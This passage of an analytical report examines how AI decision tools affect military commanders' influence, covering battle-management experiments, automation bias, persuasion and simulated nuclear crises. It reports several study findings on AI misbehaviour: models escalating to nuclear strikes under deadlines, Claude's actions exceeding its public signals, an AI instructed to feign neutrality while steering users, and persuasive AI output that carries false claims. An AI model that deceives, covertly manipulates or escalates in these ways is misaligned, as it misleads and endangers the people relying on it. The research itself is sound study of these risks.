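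The comparison is also between the best of several AI systems and typical human performance. Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately stressed the operators and given them problems outside their training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. The organisers also added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so DASH 3 was a weak test of whether the software had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude described.

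Even with these caveats, software almost certainly now drafts plans of this kind far faster than people do, and the best of it drafts them at least as well when the problem is well specified.

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment that chained together three tools: one to propose what to do about a target, one to match weapons to it, and one to build the plan. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* (2026) reports that one battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. That gain is much smaller than 400-fold, probably because people were still part of the process. If the software takes seconds and a tasking still takes ten minutes, people account for nearly all of that time, and faster software would barely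 help. The next sprint, in July 2026, moved towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Such problems are closer to the decisions generals face, but the official account gives no new viability figures.

The Air Force has published speeds and viability rates from DASH, but not the figures that would best test the premise, which are how many faulty machine plans the operators caught and whether they caught fewer as the plans multiplied. In its call for proposals for DASH 3, which BidNet Direct reproduces, it set out to learn how many chances to decide the teams missed, how free of error their decisions were, and how confident the operators felt.

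### The arithmetic of review

Two of the vendors in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. These solutions matched weapons to targets and were not full campaign plans. If a reviewer could check one per minute, checking one vendor's solutions to a single problem would take about five hours, and checking all of that vendor's solutions would take more than 100 hours.

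If *a* proposals arrive each hour, and *n* reviewers can each check *r* of them in that time, then whenever *a* is larger than *nr* the backlog after *t* hours is

backlog = (*a* − *nr*) × *t*

If software produces 6,000 options an hour and one reviewer can check 60, the backlog is 5,940 after one hour and 11,880 after two. It keeps growing for as long as the software runs.

Delays become serious even before arrivals exceed capacity, because proposals come in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals are random and some reviews take longer than others, a single reviewer who can handle *r* proposals an hour and receives *a* will finish each one an average of 1/(*r* − *a*) hours after it arrives. For a reviewer who can handle 60 an hour and receives 54, that average is ten minutes. If 59 arrive, it rises to an hour, and the target may have moved by then.

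Both formulas assume that every proposal needs its own answer. In DASH 2, however, the 300 solutions to a problem were alternatives, and the crew would use only one. A reviewer with 20 problems an hour has three minutes for each and can read three solutions. The other 297 don't pile up, since they become irrelevant once the crew has chosen, but something other than the reviewer has decided which three to show. Unreviewed proposals do pile up when they are a list of targets, because somebody has to approve or refuse each strike. US forces faced such lists in the 2026 war with Iran.

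### Ways to clear a backlog

Keeping up with one DASH 2 vendor by adding reviewers would take a hundred of them, and two hundred if the vendor doubled its computing power. The commander's influence would then depend on how well the reviewers understood what the commander wanted. Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as one another. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which people under a heavy workload received instant but misleading advice from an AI. Their individual accuracy was 50.2 percent, compared with 87.1 percent when the advice was right. Pooling the answers of eight people raised accuracy only to about 74 percent, because the bad advice had pushed them towards the same errors.

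A reviewer can also check a random sample. One who draws 60 of the 6,000 proposals and finds nothing wrong can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent are faulty. Nearly 300 could still be faulty, and if a single proposal would cause a disaster, the chance that the sample includes it is 1 in 100. Sampling helps a person decide whether to keep using the system but gives them hardly any influence over a particular action. It works much better for thousands of similar strikes on vehicles than for a few strategic options that are all different.

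Ranking is what the Air Force actually used. Ohlund uses "on the loop" more loosely than most, as he explains in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*: the computer does the recommending, triage, prioritising and sequencing, and the human will "just make some final decisions". Much of the influence then lies with whoever sets the criteria for the ranking. In DASH 2 the software ranked its solutions partly by the commander's intent, so a commander who stated that intent well could have had some influence over all 300. But people leave things out. In the case of the neighbour's air-defence battery, suppose the ranking rewards speed and low losses, and nobody has mentioned whose soldiers operate it. Jamming the radar might come 140th, and the general would never see that option. Asking for three options that differ as much as possible, instead of the three with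 the highest scores, would help. (It would help less if people simply took whatever came first, as they often do with machine advice.)

Approving proposals in batches saves the most time but leaves the commander with the least influence. Suppose a commander signs off 100 separate actions at once, each with a 97 percent chance of being sound. If the faults are independent, the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. On average three will be bad, and the commander can stop them only by also stopping the 97 good ones. A commander who always signs has zero influence over each of the three, by the measure used for the two officers.

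A second program could also check the first one's work. This seems the most promising approach for faults like the infrared sensor in cloud, which a simple rule would catch. According to Ohlund, a single correction would have raised one DASH 2 vendor's share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90. Reviewers would then have more time for faults that no rule covers, such as a strike that makes sense militarily but would bring another country into the war.

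Finally, a headquarters can slow down, either by limiting what the software produces or by letting proposals wait until somebody has read them. This is the only approach that preserves a person's influence over each action without relying on other reviewers or programs, but it also slows operations the most. The experiment with misleading advice gives it some support, since the instant answers pre-empted people's own thinking. But the slower AI in that study was also designed to be more accurate, so it is hard to say how much a pause alone would help.

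### "The Chocolate Factory"

Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, think that people under this sort of pressure will not choose among such methods in an orderly way. The title of their article *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, published in the college's journal War Room in September 2024, refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they fall behind and start hiding chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor comes back, sees no unwrapped chocolates, and orders the belt to run faster.

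In their article, Hill and Gerras dispute the standard American position that people and machines will perform better together than either would alone because they have different strengths. They doubt that human judgement is as special as this implies. Even if it is, they argue, the combination will not necessarily perform better, because the quality of a decision also depends on the conditions in which somebody makes it.

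Hill and Gerras expect those conditions to deteriorate in three steps. More sensors, more autonomous weapons and more complicated networks increase the number of decisions and how quickly they must be made. Humans then become a bottleneck, and each delay makes the next recommendation more out of date. Since asking for help fails when everyone is overloaded, and giving up goes against military culture, people improvise. They approve many machine recommendations at once, or accept them without the required scrutiny. They may also change the system's settings without permission, for instance by lowering the threshold at which it acts alone. Hill and Gerras conclude that such improvisations at best "maintain an illusion of human control" while the machines decide in practice, and that at worst people conceal failures.

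Hill and Gerras's main evidence is testimony from Israeli intelligence officers who used Lavender, a system that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza. One officer said another 36,000 targets were always waiting. A second described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person would need 200 hours to get through 36,000 targets. The testimony is strong evidence that overload and rubber-stamping have happened in a real war, though two officers' accounts cannot show how common they were. Hill and Gerras also predict that operators will secretly change a system's settings, but they give no comparable evidence that this has happened.

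Many people who worry about an illusion of control want to restore real control. Hill and Gerras think weapons that kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, and they suggest that an AI built to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a hurried person aided by software. Their 2024 War Room podcast includes the line "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." Their colleagues at the college, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, see more danger in letting machines rush people. After many wargames, they warn in War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that fast decisions may be tactically efficient but strategically disastrous.

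Much of this disagreement is about who controls the pace of decisions. Hill and Gerras assume that the people making decisions cannot slow it. That fairly describes a crew facing a salvo of missiles, and Lucy at the conveyor belt. But a president or a theatre commander is often closer to the supervisor, who controls the belt and speeds it up because the results look perfect from where she stands. Such a leader can influence the pace, but may do so badly without honest reports from below.

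### Speed of options and time to decide

The eight seconds in DASH 2 is the time software took to produce options. How long a leader has to choose depends instead on when the opportunity will pass or the damage will become irreversible, which is largely determined by enemies, distances and politics. Saving 16 minutes of staff work matters a great deal when a decision is due within the hour, as in the blockade case, but very little when it is due in a week.

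Even small units often have hours to plan. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a planning tool that the Army Cyber Institute is developing for squads and platoons. The tool has to return results within six hours, because that is roughly how long planning takes at that level. Higher headquarters take far longer to plan, and the time savings claimed there so far are modest. Scale AI, which sells such software, titled an advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. By that figure, a plan that used to take ten weeks would take a little over six.

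Leaders deciding whether to go to war have usually had days or months. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade six days after learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba, having moved away from the air strike he first favoured. Faster staff work would not have obliged him to decide on the first day. The main exception is warning of a nuclear missile attack, which may leave a president only minutes. Anthony King goes further in *AI, Automation, and War* and expects AI to play no significant role in national strategy, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review*. That seems too strong, since software could still influence what a cabinet believes, though its speed would have little to do with it.

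Leaders could use any time that software saves to think. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who works on the sprints, says in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that the tools let people consider more options and "explore the problem space" instead of solving problems in the heat of the moment. Sochia, however, described his team using the time it saved to complete four or five more taskings. The experiment was meant to show speed, so it is weak evidence of what a cabinet would do, but it suggests that people will use saved time to produce more unless somebody sets it aside for thought.

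Insisting on human work when the machine's is better can also do harm. Taken at face value, the DASH 3 figures mean that 52 of every 100 human plans would have failed, compared with three from the best software, and when military plans fail people often die. Reviewing the machine's plans can do harm too, because reviewers reject some good ones. Suppose a reviewer catches two of the three bad plans in a hundred but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good ones, or about five. Leaving aside the delay, the review is worthwhile only if letting a bad plan through does more than about two and a half times as much harm as losing a good one. That may not be true of a routine resupply flight, but a bad plan for a strike that could start a war would do so much more harm that even a slow and clumsy review would be worthwhile.

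The DASH scores are of limited use for such decisions. The judges asked whether a plan to protect the drifting ship would work, and nobody had to decide whether protecting it was worth a fight.

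## How commanders come to rely on machine advice

A leader can ask software whether the drifting ship is worth a fight and is free to ignore the answer. The second premise of the erosion argument is that such leaders still lose influence. They might accept wrong advice, choose only from the options the software presents, lose the skill to judge what they read, or let the software persuade them. Researchers have studied wrong advice and persuasion in large experiments. They know much less about the loss of skill and the selection of options, although the selection of options may matter most to a president.

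### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias often starts as a reasonable habit. A radar operator whose system has been right about two hundred aircraft in a row learns that checking is a waste of time, and stops doing it. A more accurate system can therefore make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The bias can lead operators to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because no alarm sounded.

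During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The error was more dangerous because established practice favoured the automated settings.

Fear of blame and pressure for output can each lead a commander to follow a machine's advice, just as misplaced trust can. The general deciding whether to strike the neighbour's air-defence battery, for example, might follow it for fear of blame. On pressure for output, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, relay an Israeli source's complaint about target selection in Gaza: "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".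 An officer who approves targets to raise that number may not trust the software at all.

Hill and Gerras's main example is Lavender, an Israeli system whose reviewers reportedly had only seconds per target. Kahn and colleagues think that claim was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders who set those levels had a great deal of influence, even if individual reviewers had little.

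Experts can also show automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians who had been right and then received wrong advice kept their answer in about 65 percent of cases. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Still, a wrong target recommendation could well sway an intelligence officer in a similar way if it came with a plausible photograph and a radio intercept.

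Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot programmed to be confidently wrong about half the time. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answer was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. They overrode wrong answers far more often when the researchers rewarded accuracy and gave immediate feedback. An air-defence crew can get such feedback in training, but a cabinet that goes to war based on a machine's estimate may wait months to learn whether the estimate was right, and will never learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

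### The West Point experiment

The most direct evidence on soldiers builds on a survey that Horowitz and Kahn conducted in 2022 and published in 2024. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn relate the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge.

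Because the advice was sometimes right, changing an answer was not necessarily an error, so the curve measures reliance more than over-reliance. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions on AI fully correctly. But among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately, at nearly 70 percent compared with about 50 percent for those with less.

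In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the test in return for a little course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did five easier and five harder rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After each answer they usually received a recommendation and could change their mind. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing,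 and whether it was right. This produced eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
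| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The figures of 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent, adjusted for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. On either measure, cadets made the error less than half as often as the public.

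The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The public sample barely distinguished between the two levels of testing. West Point tries to teach cadets to match their trust in a system to its proven accuracy, and their behavior is consistent with that teaching having worked.

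But the experiment cannot show that training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because people were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets were better at the task, more of them studied science or engineering, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become commonplace. AI background and practice scores did not predict the error once the researchers compared cadets with the public directly, so the cadets' advantage doesn't seem to come just from knowing more about AI. It could come from military training, from the kind of person the academy admits, or from being sent the test by their own instructors. Training half of a class and testing all of it would help settle the question. Kahn has argued elsewhere that armed forces could manage AI's risks better than companies do, because they control how their people train and which systems they test.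 The West Point results are consistent with that view but don't strongly support it.

### Rejecting right advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

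Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, at about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is probably far too high. They describe it as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and an AI adviser in four conditions out of nine, would have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, received right advice and sensibly kept the same answer would then count as averse. (The same problem would make the estimates for automation bias somewhat too low, because people who were already wrong had no right answer to abandon.)

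In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Participants also changed their answers more often when the task was harder. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people grew warier of algorithms as the stakes rose, and after seeing a usually reliable system fail. Automation bias is therefore most likely when an unsure operator faces a hard task with a system that has always worked, while aversion is more likely when a confident operator has seen the system fail and the stakes are high.

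Many generals and heads of government fit the second description, so they may well ignore machines more readily than junior officers do. But a president who distrusts AI may still trust a briefing from staff who relied on it.

Aversion to machine advice also reduces people's influence in the sense used for Reyes and Lund, since the captain of the *Vincennes* killed civilians without wanting to. But he would presumably have made the same mistake without the machine, so such cases show that automation can fail to increase influence, rather than that it reduces it.

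### Three plans out of ten

A leader who never accepts a wrong answer can still lose influence if somebody else chooses the options. Suppose a rival has seized a small island, and software has drafted ten responses, numbered from the mildest to the most violent. Plans 1 to 4 rely on diplomacy, sanctions or a blockade. Plans 5 to 10 include missile strikes on the rival's territory. From the full list, a cautious president would choose plan 2 and an aggressive one would choose plan 9. Now suppose each president sees only three of the plans and picks the one closest to their first choice.

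| Plans shown | Cautious president picks | Aggressive president picks | Influence over whether missiles are fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 2, 6 and 9 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 6, 7 and 9 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

With plans 6, 7 and 9 on the screen, both presidents choose freely and their choices still affect how many missiles are fired, but missiles hit the rival's territory whoever is president. This can happen without anyone intending it. Three plans drawn at random would all include strikes one time in six, because 20 of the 120 possible sets of three contain nothing milder than plan 5. If the software ranks plans by how quickly they would recover the island, all three will include strikes nearly every time, because blockades are slow.

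The presidents could ask for something milder, but Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain why people often don't. People tend to build the best story they can from the information in front of them and ignore what they lack. They also anchor on the first suggestion, which keeps their later judgements closer to it than they would otherwise be. Rejecting a displayed plan and inventing another takes effort, and people have little to spare under time pressure.

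An adviser can steer people even when every option is visible. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used a few lines of instructions to tell an AI to discuss four options in a balanced way and "maintain a display of neutrality" while steering the user away from the best one. A commander who watches for openly one-sided advice would have no reason to suspect such a system.

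Human advisers do all this too. Henry Kissinger joked that officials like to offer a president three choices: nuclear war, the present policy, or surrender. Software can at least produce the other seven plans in seconds, if leaders ask for them. Kahneman's findings suggest that many leaders will not ask, but those findings come from general psychology, and direct tests on commanders would be much better evidence. Researchers could give experienced officers the same crisis with different sets of three plans and count how often the officers ask for a missing one.

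### Losing the skill to judge

Judgement may also fade with disuse. An intelligence officer who has spent five years editing machine-written estimates may no longer be able to write one, and so may not notice when an estimate wrongly describes an exercise as a mobilisation. The damage would remain even if the government later switched the software off.

Most of the evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer, such as adenomas, and AI marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. The share in which 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4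 to 22.4 percent. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) set out the objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures, such as the number of adenomas per procedure, did not fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found at least one sizeable polyp in 28.3 percent of procedures before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and found polyps in 36.3 percent of procedures afterwards. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they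 found neither a lasting gain nor a loss for this group. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring as well.

The Norwegian trial is only partly reassuring. The AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Their results are also compatible with a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, which would be close to the Polish estimate. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures after losing access to the AI.

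Experiments on the general public show clearer harm over short periods. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved people's performance while they had it, but afterwards they did worse on their own and gave up more often. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review that similarly found that gains vanished or reversed once people lost access. However, Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of dozens of classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' problem-solving.

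Aviation may be the best guide to what commanders could lose. According to Margondai and colleagues, pilots who fly with automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A headquarters exists to provide roughly these last three skills. Presidents have less skill to lose, since they face too few wars to build up much through practice. But they depend on staffs who have built it up, so skill loss would probably affect a president through less capable advisers, and would take years to do so. It is therefore less of a concern for the next crisis than for a future generation of officers.

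### Persuasion

Finally, software might change a leader's mind with arguments. If a commander doubted a planned strike and typed an objection, the software could return three hundred words of facts and reasons within a second. A deputy who shared the commander's doubts would need a minute and a half to type a fifty-word response.

Those speeds come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters included four world champions, and they had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. In the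 fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had spent years raising money for that charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its output. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. It normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but about 12 under those limits. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when they had been given false claims. The volume of output that makes machine plans hard to review may therefore also make machine arguments hard to resist.

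A command post resembles these experiments in some ways, since staffs already work largely by text and officers under pressure cannot check 37 claims. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that offers little protection when a commander has to give an order the same night.

The differences probably matter more. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and many had no firm view on the policies they discussed. AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, while a military normally tells decision-support software to inform. But an officer who asks for the best case for a strike will still get persuasion, and so will a leader whose aides use AI to write their side of an argument. Most importantly, each participant talked to one persuader at a time, with nobody else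 there to object.

### National leaders and rival advisers

A president deciding whether to widen a war usually has a defence secretary, an intelligence chief and a foreign minister who want different things and can object. There may also be no answer that all informed people would call right, whereas a cadet who looks at an aircraft for ten seconds gives an answer that is right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn say that aircraft identification is work for relatively junior personnel, "rather than elites working in the White House". Their results are good evidence about the people who pass information upwards, but poor evidence about the person at the top.

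Rival advisers could protect a leader's influence, since each has a reason to find fault with the others' estimates. A machine can also serve as a rival adviser. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) formally models a decision-maker who listens to a human adviser and may also consult an AI. In the model, consulting the AI reduces the weight of the human's advice, and the human expects this and adjusts the advice to compensate.

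Suppose a president is inclined to send no ships, and gives that inclination a weight of 1 and the chief of staff's advice a weight of 3. If the chief recommends eight ships, the president sends the weighted average, which is six. If an AI with a weight of 4 then recommends none, the average falls to three. A chief who still wants six ships has to recommend sixteen. The AI makes the president less dependent on the chief of staff, but it also gives the chief a reason to exaggerate. How much the president gains depends on how well the president can recognize the exaggeration.

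The protection also depends on the advisers having separate sources, since advisers who use the same model will tend to share its mistakes. A laboratory study of single users would not reveal this. Researchers would need wargames in which experienced officials keep human advisers who disagree with one another, and the organisers change only the machine's advice.

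## How AI models behave in simulated international crises

Most published crisis simulations with AI leave out the human leader and let language models decide. They suggest what would happen if a leader lost influence over decisions, though they cannot measure how much influence a leader would keep. Deferring to a model would do little harm if it recommended roughly what a sensible president would choose, but could be catastrophic if it recommended nuclear strikes that no sensible president would order.

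### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, and Beta had the larger army.

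On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intended action and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, without seeing the other's action. The actions came from a ladder of 30 steps. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 rose from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. Payne gave each step a number between −95 and 1,000 for scoring, but showed the models only the descriptions.

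The side that chose the higher step generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap. For example, if Alpha launched a full conventional assault (80) while Beta set off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration (250), Beta gained territory. A side that got five points ahead won outright. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the increase was accidental.

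In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side took an action at or above step 450, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. In 16 games, at least one side went as far as threatening the other's cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing steps 725 and 950.

The figure of 20 games may slightly overstate nuclear use, because steps 850 and 950 are threats. A model that jumped straight to 850 would count as crossing the threshold without using a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before any nuclear strike.

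No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing, though a losing model might fight less hard. The mildest action taken, returning forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents seldom backed off in response to nuclear action. After an action at 450 or above, the other side moved to a lower step less than one time in five.

Claude's actions matched its public signals 84 percent of the time at low steps, but 70 percent of its actions at steps between 200 and 500 went further than those signals. A president who let such a model draft both the messages to a rival and the military plans might find that the two did not match.

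### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
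| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly kept to mild steps while its rivals took territory. It escalated to 450 or above in only one of those six games, but in all eight games with a deadline. In one scenario, mineral deposits would go to whoever held more territory on turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and it chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

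GPT-5.2 lost all three of its games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one. The samples are tiny, but if deadlines made no difference, its three wins would all fall in the games with deadlines only one time in 20.

A more serious problem is that the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines from the open-ended ones, which were about alliances and shifts of power. One deadline scenario warned of an imminent nuclear attack and told each side that whoever struck first would probably survive. Another told leaders that defeat meant prison or execution and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. The contest over minerals is better evidence, since nothing in it threatened either state's survival and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its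 games there.

The deadlines removed the later turns in which a losing side could recover, but did not shorten the time that models had to think. Automation could create similar deadlines in a real crisis. If a rival's automated forces could seize an island within hours, a president could not wait for diplomacy the following week. Payne's results suggest that AI advice may become more violent when leaders have the least time to examine it.

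Deadlines also make peacetime testing less reliable. A military staff that had tried GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have judged it cautious. Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2 in this way in two games with deadlines, citing its record of not following through on threats just before GPT-5.2 attacked. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for violence rather than an absolute prohibition, though he cannot check this from outside OpenAI.

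### The same model in other experiments

Earlier experiments also found escalation, but much less nuclear use. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in separate simulations, with one model controlling all eight fictional nations for 14 turns. None of the models significantly de-escalated over the 14 turns, even from a peaceful start, and all of them built up their nations' armed forces. But GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 percent of its actions. Only a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them often, in about 7 percent of its actions.

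*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares AI models with people, which Payne's study does not. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models were not closer to people. The models were more aggressive than the experts on some actions but also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, so Payne's summary of the study, that the models were significantly more aggressive, is too strong.

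Lamparth and colleagues also told the models that a team's members were all strict pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths. Neither description significantly changed what the models chose, so by the measure used for Reyes and Lund, the simulated leaders' views had almost no influence. Newer models may well do better, but this is worth testing before a leader relies on a model to work out what the leader would want.

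Two studies from August 2026 used newer models as well as GPT-5.2. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real states in 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game. Their side had nuclear weapons, the opponent could not retaliate, and the instructions said the leadership expected to win.

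GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from one experiment to another:

| Experiment | Task | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reached step 450 or above in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | Reached step 450 or above in 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real state, one question at a time | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
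| Touchent | Make one move against a defenceless opponent | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |

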